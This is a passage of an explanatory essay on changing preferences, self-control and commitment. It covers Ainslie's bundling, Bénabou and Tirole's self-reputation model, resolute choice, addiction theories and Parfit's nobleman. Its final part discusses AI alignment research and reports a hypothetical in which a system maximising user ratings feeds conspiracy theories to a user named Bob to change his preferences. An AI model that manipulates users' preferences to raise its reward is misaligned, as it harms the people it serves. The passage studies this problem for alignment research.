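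A systematic review, *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, found four experiments on such series, and three had positive results. In the two that compared a suggestion with a binding choice, people became more patient after the suggestion and more patient still under the binding choice. So the prospect of a series seems to help some people even when nothing holds them to it, although a binding choice helps many more. Hearing about the later occasions may have helped simply by drawing attention to the delayed rewards. Ainslie himself says that self-prediction is notoriously hard to study by experiment and that brain imaging has not yet found any activity that corresponds to it.

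His account also does not explain why a lapse should change a person's forecast if she already knows how impatient she is and so learns nothing from it. Bénabou and Tirole fill this gap by supposing that she does not know how impatient she is.

### A reputation with oneself

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a person is unsure how strong her will is. She finds out when a craving comes, but afterwards she can recall only what she did, not how the craving felt. Bénabou and Tirole support this assumption with evidence that people remember pain, hunger and craving poorly once the feeling has passed. Past actions often leave a trace and are harder to misremember than motives.

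The model covers two days, each with a morning and an afternoon. In an example with illustrative payoffs, a smoker can spend the morning smoking freely, which is worth a = 40 to her at once, or she can try to abstain. If she tries, a craving arrives in the afternoon. She can then hold out, which lowers her payoff by c = 18 but brings later benefits of B = 78, or give in, which brings a later benefit of b = 45 because she smoked less. When calm, she values holding out at 60, trying and giving in at 45, and not trying at 40.

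Temptation distorts both decisions. In the morning she divides the immediate pleasure by γ = 0.8, so smoking freely feels like 50. In the afternoon she divides the discomfort of the craving by β, so it feels like 22.5 if she is strong-willed (β = 0.8) and 36 if she is weak-willed (β = 0.5). The benefit of holding out instead of giving in is 78 − 45 = 33. With nothing else at stake, a strong-willed smoker therefore holds out and a weak-willed one gives in.

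On the second day nothing else is at stake, because no third day follows. That morning, she assigns probability ρ to being strong-willed. Trying is worth 60ρ + 45(1 − ρ) to her, and she tries only if this is at least 50, so ρ must be at least 1/3. Her first-day self wants her to try regardless of ρ, because to that self even a failed attempt is worth 45 and not trying is worth 40. Her first-day self therefore has a reason to protect her confidence.

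Suppose she starts with ρ at 1/3 or above, is in fact weak-willed, and faces the craving on the first afternoon. If she gives in, she will remember it tomorrow, conclude that she is weak-willed and not try again. She then loses another 45 − 40 = 5, if she does not discount between the two days. Holding out now therefore brings 33 + 5 = 38, against a craving that feels like 36, so she holds out. A strong-willed smoker does the same, so neither learns anything from the first day, and both try again on the second.

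A smoker who starts with less confidence has a harder time. If ρ is 0.2 and both types always held out, a clean record would tell her nothing. Her confidence would stay at 0.2, she would not try tomorrow, and a weak-willed smoker would have no reason to hold out today. In equilibrium the weak-willed type holds out half the time. A clean record then raises her confidence to

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × ½) = 1/3

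which makes her just indifferent about trying again. She tries with probability 0.6, so a clean record is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 to a weak-willed smoker. This is exactly the difference between 36 and 33, and it leaves her indifferent between holding out and giving in. Two people with the same β can thus differ in self-control because one of them has more confidence.

Memory matters in a similar way. If the smoker will remember a lapse only with probability λ, she loses at most 5λ in reputation by giving in, which is too little to deter her when λ is below 0.6. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why people keep diaries of what they eat, or put the money for rent and for fun in separate envelopes. Both practices make lapses harder to forget without restricting what a person can do. In one survey they cite, 37 per cent of respondents set themselves a detailed budget, and 45 per cent of those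 said that without it their spending would rise a great deal. The smoker also has a motive to discard the diary after a bad day, so keeping records is another rule she has to enforce.

The model implies that a strict upbringing can discourage later attempts at self-control. If someone forces the smoker with ρ = 0.2 to abstain on the first day, she learns nothing about her will and doesn't try on the second. If she had been free to smoke and had held out, she would have tried with probability 0.6. Bénabou and Tirole calculate that outside control helps people with very little confidence, harms those with a moderate amount and makes no difference to those with a lot.

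All of this requires conflicting selves as well as uncertainty. If γ were 1, smoking freely would feel like 40 in the morning, and she would try again however little she trusted herself. A lapse would then do her reputation no harm and would not deter her. An agent with consistent preferences can learn about her own character from her actions, but she has no reason to hold out just to influence what she will later believe. When Bénabou and Tirole wrote, they knew of no study that had directly tested whether concern for self-reputation sustains personal rules.

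### When a rule becomes a compulsion

Most rules allow exceptions, and the smoker may have good reason to give in on a terrible day. Bénabou and Tirole study this by making the craving harder to bear at some times than at others. Their smoker follows one of four basic patterns, or a mixture of them.

| Pattern | Strong-willed, easy day | Strong-willed, hard day | Weak-willed, easy day | Weak-willed, hard day |
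|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | holds out | gives in | gives in | gives in |
| Flexible | holds out | gives in | holds out | gives in |
| Bright-line | holds out | holds out | holds out | gives in |
| Compulsive | holds out | holds out | gives in | gives in |

This example keeps the earlier payoffs, except that one day in five is hard, with a craving that costs 36 instead of 18. The weak-willed β is only 0.4, so a weak-willed smoker gives in even on easy days. On a hard day the benefit of holding out is still 33, so anyone thinking calmly would advise smoking. To a strong-willed smoker during the craving, the cost feels like 36/0.8 = 45, which is 12 more than the benefit.

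She may still hold out. If she convinces herself that she is strong-willed, she will try again tomorrow, which is worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 45 = 57. If she doesn't, she may not try, which is worth 40. The difference of 17 exceeds the 12 she loses today. When her initial confidence is below 5/12, the level she now needs to try again, she has to prove herself even on hard days. If she starts with more confidence, there is also a second equilibrium, in which she accepts the hard day as an excuse for giving in and thinks no less of herself.

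To an outsider she seems to care too much about the future, as if her β were above 1, but she is too strict because she fears that her β is low. Bénabou and Tirole suggest misers, workaholics and people with anorexia as examples. The model shows how a fear of weakness could produce such behaviour, but it is not evidence that it does, and anorexia may have quite different causes.

They do cite some evidence that people find their own rules too strict. Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson offered people a choice of prizes for a lottery. About a quarter chose a luxury such as a massage or a gourmet meal over cash of equal or higher value. When the choice was between cash and credit towards groceries, 92 per cent took the cash. Those who chose the luxury said they would have felt bound to spend the money on something useful, such as the rent.

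Flexible rules also depend on honest record-keeping. If a weak-willed smoker can't tell afterwards whether a day was hard or easy, she can excuse any lapse by remembering the day as hard, and the flexible pattern is no longer an equilibrium. She then loses some control on easy days, becomes too strict on hard ones, or both. This may be why people who give up alcohol often prefer "never" to "seldom", since "seldom" lets them argue about whether a particular drink is allowed.

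### Intentions and the decision not to reconsider

Michael Bratman, an American philosopher, developed an account of self-governance in the 1980s that requires no second player. Its main idea, as Roy (2005) explains in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, is that an intention is a relatively stable state of mind, distinct from beliefs and desires, that commits a person to acting and to leaving certain questions closed. Someone who intends to get a doctorate thinks about supervisors and topics, and stops considering careers that rule a doctorate out. People need intentions because they have too little time and attention to rethink everything at every moment.

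In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack built this idea into a design for an artificial agent. The agent ignores options that conflict with its current plan unless a quick test flags one as worth considering. Pollack and Marc Ringuette later tried a simple version in which an agent moves around a grid and earns points by filling holes. It reconsiders its target only if a new hole is worth at least v points more than the current one.

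The person in the exercise example could use such a rule. When the day comes, resting is worth 2 units more to her than exercising. If she reopens a decision only for a gain of more than 3 units, she goes to the gym without needing a theory about how her later selves will respond. But the rule would also make her turn down a better plan worth 2 units more. And to judge whether the gain exceeds 3 units, she has to think about how pleasant it would be to stay at home, which is the kind of thinking the intention should have spared her.

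Roy argues that an ideally rational agent gains nothing from intentions, because it can work out a complete strategy. Such a strategy specifies an action for every decision the agent might face and does everything a plan could do. Only agents with limited reasoning need plans to simplify their decisions. This answers the question for standard game theory. But Roy's ideal agents by definition have no weakness of will, so his argument leaves open whether an intention could help a perfect reasoner whose preferences will change.

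The philosopher Richard Holton observes that temptation often changes a person's judgement as well as her desires. Someone who has resolved not to smoke may sincerely believe by evening that one cigarette would be best. On Holton's account, a resolution combines an intention to abstain with a second intention not to let such changes sway her. Liberman, in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, objects that whatever weakens the first intention can weaken the second too. Holton could reply that it is easier not to reopen a question than to answer it correctly under temptation. That is plausible before anyone has offered her a cigarette, but less so once she is holding one.

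### Resolute choice

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen make the bolder claim that it can be rational to carry out a plan even after reconsidering it and finding another option more attractive. McClennen called this resolute choice. Ulysses' options in the earlier example show its appeal.

| Outcome | Value to Ulysses in port | Value to Ulysses within earshot |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, keeps his resolution | 4 | 4 |
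| Long route | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Short route, jumps overboard | 3 | 6 |

The last column shows the value of the long route as judged at the moment when Ulysses would otherwise have heard the song. Under consistent planning, he takes the long route. If he could keep a resolution, both selves would do better, getting 4 instead of 3.5, and he wouldn't need the rope or the crew.

The obvious objection is that Ulysses, once within earshot, can get 6 by jumping. His decision in port is in the past, so he gets nothing extra for sticking to it. If he still wanted to sail on, he wouldn't need a resolution, and if he wants to jump, keeping it means acting against his own preferences. The objection is somewhat weaker when the stakes are lower. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) has Ulysses leave his office and pass a bar called the Sirens while Penelope waits at home with dinner. From a distance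 he would rather go home, but he knows that his friends will call him in if he comes closer. Few people would think him irrational for walking on.

McClennen replies that the proper comparison is between ways of choosing. An agent who can be resolute ends up with 4, while one who always follows his current preference ends up with 3.5, because his earlier self never lets him near the Sirens. The resolute agent does better by the standards of both selves. This gives Ulysses a good reason to want to be resolute. Whether it also gives him a reason to stay on board once he hears the song depends on whether rationality applies to whole plans or to single acts.

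Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle isolates this issue. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if at midnight she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and she keeps it whether or not she drinks. By the afternoon she has no reason to drink, and since she knows this at midnight, she apparently can't form the intention. Gauthier thinks she should drink, because adopting the plan and carrying it out leaves her better off than never adopting it. By the same test, Ulysses should stay on board, since without the resolution he would have taken the long route.

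Bratman disagrees about the toxin. He thinks it matters how the person will see her decision when the plan is over. She will be glad if she refuses the toxin, but she may well regret abandoning a diet for one good dinner, and a planning agent can take that regret into account when deciding whether to eat it. His test therefore supports many resolutions against temptation without requiring anyone to drink the toxin. But it assumes that the later attitude counts for more than the present one, and a person facing temptation can ask why it should.

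Other philosophers reject the objection's premise that a person must work out at each moment what it is most rational to do then. *Resolution and Resolve* questions this assumption and traces it to rational choice theory in economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes problems in which every choice in a series seems to serve a person's concerns, but the series as a whole serves them badly. These problems give some support to judging plans as wholes, but they don't settle which self's concerns a plan should serve.

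The two approaches also make different predictions about a temptation that will never return. Ainslie's rule gives no reason to resist it, because the person has no later choices to protect, and on the last day of Bénabou and Tirole's model the weak-willed smoker always gives in. A resolute person could still resist. If people regularly resisted such temptations, that would be evidence that bundling and self-reputation don't fully explain willpower. This would be hard to test, though, because someone who sees every temptation as a test of character will always expect similar choices later.

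Updateless decision theory, which grew out of discussions on the web forum LessWrong, has the same structure as resolute choice. It tells an agent to follow the policy that was best in advance, even if another action looks better once the agent knows its situation. In a standard example, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him on arrival. Once in town, she gains nothing by paying. If she follows the policy that was best in advance, she will pay anyway, so the driver predicts this and gives her the lift. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* treats such recommendations as being about cooperation with one's past self, separate from the question of which action is best now.

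In the desert example, the traveller's past and present selves have different information but the same aims. When preferences change, the theory must also specify the moment at which the policy was best. In the cake example, the best policy in the first period differs from the best policy one period earlier. Resolute choice has the same problem whenever the selves disagree about which plan to stick to.

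### Distrust among selves who want the same thing

Selves can also fail to cooperate when their preferences agree completely. A woman might work late every night because she doubts that she would work hard tomorrow even if she went to bed early. A small game from 2026 models this problem. Each day one self chooses an action worth 0, 1 or 2, which could stand for a wasted day, a tired day's work and a rested day's work. All the selves discount exponentially with the same δ and care about the same stream of payoffs, so there is no time inconsistency.

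Suppose that every self chooses 1 as long as all the earlier ones have done so, and that after any deviation every self chooses 0 forever. Sticking to 1 is worth

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ)

A self that chooses 2 gets 2 today and nothing afterwards. Sticking to 1 is worth 1/(1 − δ), which is at least 2 if δ is at least ½. No self can then gain by changing only its own action, so the pattern is a Nash equilibrium. Yet the selves could all have had 2 every day, and each would prefer that.

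Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium. After a deviation, the next self is supposed to choose 0 and expects all the others to do the same whatever it does. By choosing 2 it would get 2 instead of nothing, so the punishment is an empty threat. Only the pattern in which every self chooses 2 is subgame perfect. Let v be the lowest total that any subgame-perfect equilibrium can give. A self can always choose 2 today and be sure of at least v from tomorrow on, so v ≥ 2 + δv. Therefore v is at least 2/(1 − δ), which is also the highest possible total.

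The game's author still does not dismiss the bad equilibrium. Agents who could fix their whole policy at the start could also fix their threats. A theory in which they instead reconsider whenever someone defies a threat fails to explain why people carry out punishments that no longer benefit them, as when they act out of vengefulness or when prisons and schools punish more harshly than deterrence would justify. A woman whose idea of herself is based on distrust might actually give up after one early night, which would make her threat credible.

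This is a fair point about people, but it changes the game's payoffs. If giving up after a lapse matters to the woman's sense of who she is, the payoffs are no longer 0, 1 and 2, and subgame perfection might allow the punishment. If they are still 0, 1 and 2, the punishing self forgoes 2 units to enforce a threat that has already failed. Under Gauthier's test, that self should stop, because carrying out the threat leaves her worse off than if she had never adopted it.

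In a 2025 model, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx treats trust between selves as a repeated game. A day self makes commitments, and a night self has an incentive to keep them to build a reputation. In one paper, he asks whether expected utility maximisers, agents that pick the option with the highest probability-weighted value, have "commitment issues". For illustration, suppose Day decides whether to go out for a single drink, and Night decides whether to stop at one. If Day stays at home, both get 0. If Day goes out and Night stops at one drink, both get 2. If Night carries on drinking, Night gets 3 and Day gets −1.

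On a single evening Night would carry on, so Day stays at home. If the game repeats and Day will never go out again after a broken promise, Night gets 2/(1 − δ) from keeping its word and 3 from breaking it, so it keeps its word if δ is at least 1/3. Day's threat is credible, unlike the one in the game of distrust, because once Night expects Day never to trust it again, Night has no reason to hold back and Day is right to stay at home.

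The threat can still be renegotiated, since Day could forgive one bad night just as a saver could forgive her own lapse. This is one reason Bénabou and Tirole avoid repeated games of this kind. In their model, a lapse that the smoker remembers changes what she believes about her own will, and no agreement between her selves can restore her earlier confidence.

De Font-Reaulx must also assume that the same Day and Night return in every round, although each round represents a different date. They are then lasting parts of a person who take turns, rather than successive selves in Strotz's sense. If each Night were a new player who cared only about that evening, Night would take the 3 and Day would stay at home.

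## From 1976: tastes and values that change for reasons other than impatience

Discounting explains why a person's choices change as a date approaches, but not why someone who has taken heroin wants more of it, or why a new parent cares about things that used to bore her. Shefrin lists impatience as one of three ways utility functions change over time. The other two affect how a person trades one good against another, and one risk against another. Samuelson's formula leaves out much of this because it assumes that the pleasure of each period depends only on what a person consumes in that period.

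### The potential addict

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond described a person who is curious about an addictive drug. She first decides whether to try it and, if she does, she then decides whether to stop or carry on. Beforehand she would most like to try it and stop, and she would rather abstain than become addicted. But the first dose changes her ranking. Some illustrative numbers, with no discounting at all, are:

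| Outcome | Value before the first dose | Value after the first dose |
|---|---|---|
| Tries the drug and stops | 10 | 5 |
| Never tries it | 6 | no longer possible |
| Becomes addicted | 0 | 8 |

A naive person takes the first dose planning to stop but becomes addicted, an outcome she values at 0 in advance. A sophisticated person sees that she would carry on, so she never tries the drug and gets 6. A precommitted person, perhaps one whose friend has agreed to lock the rest away, tries it once, stops and gets 10. Strotz's theorem doesn't rule out this problem, because the drug causes the change in preferences and would do so even in someone who discounts exponentially. Unlike Ulysses, whose preferences return to normal once he has sailed past the Sirens, the addict may not get her old preferences back.

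Neither the naive nor the sophisticated person behaves as though she had one ranking of the three outcomes. The sophisticated person chooses stopping over abstaining if carrying on is impossible, abstaining over addiction if a single dose always leads to addiction, and addiction over stopping if somebody has already given her the first dose. Her choices form a cycle, like those of the woman with the apple, the cherry and the banana. The naive person abstains if one dose always leads to addiction, but becomes an addict if she also has the option of stopping, which she never uses.

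Hammond called such choices incoherent. In his abstract, reprinted in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, he adds that under special assumptions naive and sophisticated choices are coherent only when they coincide, as in the cake example with logarithmic utility.

Someone can end up addicted without having been naive. Suppose the first dose changes her tastes only with probability p. Trying the drug is then worth 10(1 − p) in advance, which is more than 6 if p is below 0.4. Of the people who correctly put their risk at 0.3 and try the drug, three in ten will become addicted.

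Naive people may also learn. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) measures the gap between a naive agent and a sophisticated one by how many rounds of training the naive agent needs to close it. Each round brings her strategy at least one period closer to the sophisticated one, so T − 1 rounds are enough for a problem with T periods. This suits someone who repeatedly faces the same kind of decision, but a potential addict may learn her first lesson too late, unless she can learn from other people's lives.

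### Fixed tastes and a changing stock of skill

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, denied that tastes change in any of these cases. On their account, people want things such as the enjoyment of music, and they use goods, time and skill to produce them. Someone who has listened to a lot of music gets more enjoyment out of an hour of it, so each unit of enjoyment takes her less time. She then consumes more enjoyment for the same reason that people buy more of a good when its price falls. Stigler and Becker called her accumulated skill "consumption capital".

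With heroin, the commodity is euphoria, and past euphoria reduces rather than increases the capacity to produce more, so each unit takes more of the drug. Whether the person then uses more heroin depends on the elasticity of her demand for euphoria, the percentage by which she cuts back when its price rises by 1 per cent. The table assumes that enjoyment equals the stock of capital multiplied by the time or amount of drug used, and that elasticity is constant.

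| Commodity | Capital | Cost per unit | Elasticity | Amount enjoyed | Time or drug used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | × 4 | × ¼ | 2 | × 16 | × 4 |
| Music | × 4 | × ¼ | ½ | × 2 | × ½ |
| Euphoria | × ¼ | × 4 | ½ | × ½ | × 2 |
| Euphoria | × ¼ | × 4 | 2 | × 1/16 | × ¼ |

In the third row, the user doubles her dose and gets half the euphoria, though her tastes haven't changed. Stigler and Becker concluded that inelastic demand causes addiction to heroin, reversing the usual view that addiction makes demand inelastic. They also let the user look ahead and take into account the capacity for euphoria that today's dose will take away, so she uses less than the simple calculation implies, and possibly none. If she foresees all this and still takes the drug, their theory implies that preventing her would make her worse off.

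They applied the same reasoning to habit and to age. A shopper may seem loyal to one shop only because searching for a better price takes time. If a search costs C, the price is p and the result of a search goes out of date at a rate d per purchase, she should make about √(2C/(dp)) purchases between searches. If C is $5, p is $10 and d is 1 per cent, that is ten purchases. Old people may keep to their customs in a changing society because they have few years left to benefit from learning new ones.

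Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove their thesis directly and asked readers to judge it by its results. It pushes economists to look for a price or a constraint when they might otherwise have stopped at "her tastes changed". But an observer can't see consumption capital, so without an independent measure of skill, the theory can fit almost any history. If someone listens to more music, the theory says her stock of consumption capital must have risen, and if she gives music up, the stock must have fallen or her time must have become more valuable.

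### Evidence that could tell the two apart

Even a lifetime of purchases is a poor guide to whether a person's tastes changed. Donaldson and Selden reached their negative result by treating her successive selves as separate people who each receive a fixed share of one income. If each self would double every purchase when her income doubled, an existing theorem about groups implies that the selves together buy what some single consumer would buy. *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (2023) gives exact tests of whether a naive or a sophisticated agent could have made a given set of choices, but only for data that meet certain assumptions.

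Stigler and Becker's own test uses people's responses to price changes. With an elasticity of ½, a 10 per cent rise in the price of heroin cuts its use by about 5 per cent in the short run. For a music lover with an elasticity of 2, a similar rise in the cost of listening cuts it by about 17 per cent. The difference can show whether an addiction is harmful or beneficial in their sense, but not whether tastes are fixed, because a drug that changed its users' tastes could also make them insensitive to price. Sudden quitting doesn't show whether tastes are fixed either, since later versions of the fixed-taste theory predict that strong addictions end abruptly.

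A person's attitude to her own future options reveals more than her choices do. Gul and Pesendorfer show that preferences over whole decision problems can identify a consistent planner. In Hammond's example, the sophisticated person values the full problem at 6 and values it at 10 without the option to carry on. She would give up as much as 4 units to remove that option, whereas an accurate forecaster with fixed tastes would give up nothing.

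Ainslie, in *Dangers of Willpower*, points out that some drug users buy disulfiram, which makes drinkers ill if they drink, or naloxone, which blocks the effect of opioids. He accepts that conventional utility theory could explain how a naive person becomes addicted and why an experienced user might prefer the drug without ambivalence, but he thinks it cannot account for someone who dreads a choice she expects to make. Yuengert, an economist at Pepperdine University, similarly says that the theories of rational addiction that developed from Stigler and Becker's paper explain some features of addiction but not why addicts and potential addicts restrict their own options.

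This counts heavily against the view that addicts have fixed tastes and choose correctly, but less against the view that their tastes are fixed. *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (Bernheim and Rangel 2002) proposes that cues associated with a drug lead the brain to represent a decision incompletely. The user then makes a mistake by her own unchanged standards, and if she expects such mistakes, she has good reason to guard against them. Both this theory and Hammond's allow for commitment, so telling them apart requires evidence of what users prefer when the cues are absent. A user who still prefers to carry on when far from any reminder of the drug has probably changed her preferences. If she wants to stop whenever she is calm and somewhere unfamiliar, mistakes are the better explanation.

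Ageing is harder to interpret. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite research in which older people gave more priority to emotional stability and close relationships as evidence that preferences change over a lifetime. But the same research attributes this shift partly to a shorter expected future, which is the kind of constraint Stigler and Becker had in mind. If a shorter expected future fully explains the shift, young people who expect to die soon should make the same choices as old people.

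We could tell a person who will later convert everything her later self will know. If she then agrees with her later self, she had lacked information. If she understands exactly what she will come to believe and is still appalled, the change is difficult to describe as a new skill or a lower price.

### The Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, described someone like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man who asks for her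 consent as someone else.

When he does ask in middle age, she may well think that she made her promise to the young man and that her husband can't release her from it, much as nobody can release her from a promise to the dead. Parfit used the case to suggest that speaking of successive selves can be a natural way to describe how a person changes, without implying that two people literally lived in one body.

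Ulysses' rope is easier to defend than the nobleman's commitment, because Ulysses approves of the rope both before and after the song. The nobleman's change of mind may last for the rest of his life, so no later self may be grateful for the commitment. Strotz's rule of trusting decisions about distant periods doesn't help either, because the nobleman's earlier and later selves disagree about the land at every date.

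If we defend the document by saying that giving land to poor peasants is right, we are relying on the peasants' claim to the land, and the fact that he signed it himself adds little. Suppose a young conservative fears that he will become a socialist, and makes his wife promise to stop him from giving anything away. He is binding his later self in the same way. Anyone who thinks that the first wife should keep her promise and the second should break hers is relying on a judgement about land.

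Another defence is that people may dispose of their own property in ways they will regret. An irrevocable gift made at 25 still binds the giver at 60, and few people object to that. This seems right for the gift itself, but it gives less support to the promise, which requires the wife to treat the man she lives with as having no say.

### A weight for every self

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a more even-handed rule in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). A person should give each of her past, present and future selves a weight, and choose the option with the highest weighted sum of their utilities. In a simple case, she has two options and her past selves don't care about either.

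| | Value to the present self | Value to the future self |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 2 |
| Option B | 4 | 7 |

If the present self has weight w and the future self 1 − w, she should choose A when

10w + 2(1 − w) > 4w + 7(1 − w)

This simplifies to 6w > 5(1 − w), so her choice changes from B to A when w rises above 5/11, or about 0.45. With equal weights she chooses A. If there is also a past self who values B at 3 more than A, and all three selves have equal weight, she chooses B, because 5 + 3 is greater than 6.

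The calculation assumes that a unit of utility means the same for both selves. But each utility function only represents one self's preferences, and it would represent them equally well if all its numbers were doubled. Doubling the future self's values to 4 and 14 would raise the threshold for w from 5/11 to 5/8, and equal weights would then favour B, although neither self's preferences would have changed.

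One way to fix the scale is to give each self's worst option 0 and her best option 1, which makes the threshold ½. This treats a self who barely cares the same as one whose whole life depends on the decision. Another way is to find something both selves care about equally, such as avoiding a week of flu, and measure everything else against it. Successive selves share a body and many memories, so they probably have more of these common reference points than two strangers do. But this method still assumes that the flu matters equally to both selves, and that assumption is least secure after the kind of upheaval the theory was designed for.

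A present self that can choose the weights freely can give itself a weight of 1 and ignore the other selves. A rule that always favours the present self also brings back time inconsistency. Suppose that whichever self is present gets a weight of 0.6. Today A scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 and B scores 5.2. After the change, the old self has a weight of 0.4 and the new one 0.6, so A scores 5.2 and B scores 5.8. She plans A and, if she can still switch, does B. To avoid this, each self must keep the same weight as time passes, which resembles Tyson's condition for discount functions. But an agent with such weights has one unchanging utility function built out of several, and her selves no longer disagree about what to do.

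Parfit's work suggests giving less weight to selves with whom one has less in common. By that rule, the young nobleman and the landowner he may become could largely ignore each other.

In the case of parenthood, the choice also determines which future self will exist. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that someone who has never had a child can't know what having one will be like for her, or how it will change what she cares about. If A is staying childless and B is having a child, the 2 and the 7 come from two different possible people. The weighted sum also favours anything that makes a future self easy to please. If a pill would make her future self value A at 12 instead of 2, A would have the higher sum at every weight, but that is a doubtful reason to take the pill.

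### Standards of success for artificial agents

Designers of artificial assistants face these questions when they decide what the assistant should maximise. In the post *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, Stuart Armstrong considers a person who discounts two kinds of reward at different rates. Suppose a treat gives her 5 units of pleasure and takes away 3 units of health, and she multiplies pleasure by 0.5 and health by 0.9 for each day of delay. A treat today is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to her, but one tomorrow is worth 2.5 − 2.7 = −0.2. So each day she takes a treat and plans to have none from the next day on. Armstrong considers three ways for an artificial agent to make her preferences consistent.

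- It could freeze her present weights. Ten days later, pleasure would have only about 0.3 per cent of its original weight relative to health, so she would in effect lose one of her two sources of reward.
- It could discount both rewards at the same rate. A treat would then be worth having at any distance, and she would start to make long-term plans around treats.
- It could ask how she sees her own life. If she thinks of treats as a harmless quirk, the agent would design a new reward that keeps roughly the present share of them. If she thinks of them as a sin, it would freeze the weights.

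Success means staying true to her present weights in the first case, treating the two rewards equally in the second, and matching her picture of herself in the third. A commenter on the post argues that freezing is correct by definition, because any agent that designs a successor will want it to share the agent's current aims. But she could make the same argument tomorrow, when it would support a different set of weights.

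Armstrong's person changes only as time passes, but an assistant can also change the person it serves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds this influence to the standard model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process. That model consists of situations, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead to new situations, and a reward for each step. The paper adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for a step depends on θ, and the system's actions can change θ.

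In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, who rates every further exposure at +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so a system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him. They also prove a general result for simple cases where the system can make a single, permanent change to how a person evaluates things. If the person's average rating after the change would be higher than any average possible without it, then making the change maximises the total over a long enough period.

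A reader may feel that only the original Bob should count. Yet Carroll and colleagues show that a different story with exactly the same numbers can make the influence look welcome, just as the two noblemen differ only in what they believe about land. The correct standard therefore can't always be derived from the structure of the problem. They compare eight candidates:

| Standard | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
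|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Favours making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Favours any influence that she ends up endorsing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early views or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her to improve on that |
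| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided her preferences develop as they would have done anyway | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Still permits quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One evaluation chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could arise | Often allows only inaction |

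A case adapted from Parfit shows the weakness of initial reward. Derek most wants to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy, but he will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he rates each step at −10. Pettigrew's weighted sum would at least count those later ratings.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction by the standards of every possible θ. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other can improve on for some θ without being worse for another. Suppose inaction would give each self in the earlier table 5. Options A and B would both fail, because A gives the future self only 2 and B gives the present self only 4. An option worth 6 to each would pass. In Bob's case, only inaction passes.

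Carroll and colleagues doubt that any of the eight is right in every situation. They take some comfort that people help friends whose preferences change, in ways most of them find acceptable, without a theory of how to do it.

Kanwal and Tran reply that ParetoUD is too conservative to be useful, because inaction always satisfies it and often nothing else will. This repeats a weakness that Carroll and colleagues had already acknowledged. The more interesting difference is in the target. Kanwal and Tran take success to be a person's well-being over the whole period, which a system can only estimate, and they restrict how it may pursue that estimate:

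- It must not create more than a limited amount of conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- Looking back from the end of the period, she must not reject what happened by more than a set tolerance.
- Both the total change in her preferences and the speed of that change must stay within limits, relative to some baseline.
- It must not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
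- The less certain it is about her preferences, the more it must keep her future options open.

The limits on change could protect Bob, who is converted in a single step, and the rule about factual beliefs probably would too. Unlike ParetoUD, the framework also allows a tutor or therapist to change people for the better. But Kanwal and Tran do not settle how to measure a change in preferences, how much change to allow or what baseline to use. They suggest a human tutor as the baseline in education, and concede that comparing with no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction.

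Which action meets the requirement that the person approve at the end also depends on when the period ends. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order a burger. The assistant is in the same position as the nobleman's wife. Alice may condemn it for refusing if the period ends that evening, but for ordering the burger if the period ends ten years later, after she has had a heart attack.

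## From 1978: planners, doers and societies of mind

In Strotz's model, only one self is present at a time. But someone who holds a cigarette and tries not to light it seems to have two preferences at once. Shefrin and Thaler (1978) tried to model this conflict in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*. A 1969 book by Donald McIntosh had distinguished purposes that change over time from purposes that clash at a single moment. Shefrin and Thaler adopted this distinction and argued that Strotz had covered only the first kind.

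They also argued that a change of preference is not enough to explain commitment. If at three in the afternoon a man prefers fish for dinner but knows he will prefer meat by dinner time, the change alone doesn't tell him which to buy. Another man always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and can smell the kitchen. He has a good reason to phone in his order at three, because he regards his afternoon preference as the right one. Strotz had made that kind of judgement on the consumer's behalf, whereas Shefrin and Thaler assigned it to a part of the consumer they called the planner. Their model assumes the planner's authority without arguing for it, so it can't be used to settle whose wishes should count when two selves disagree.

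### A planner with two tools

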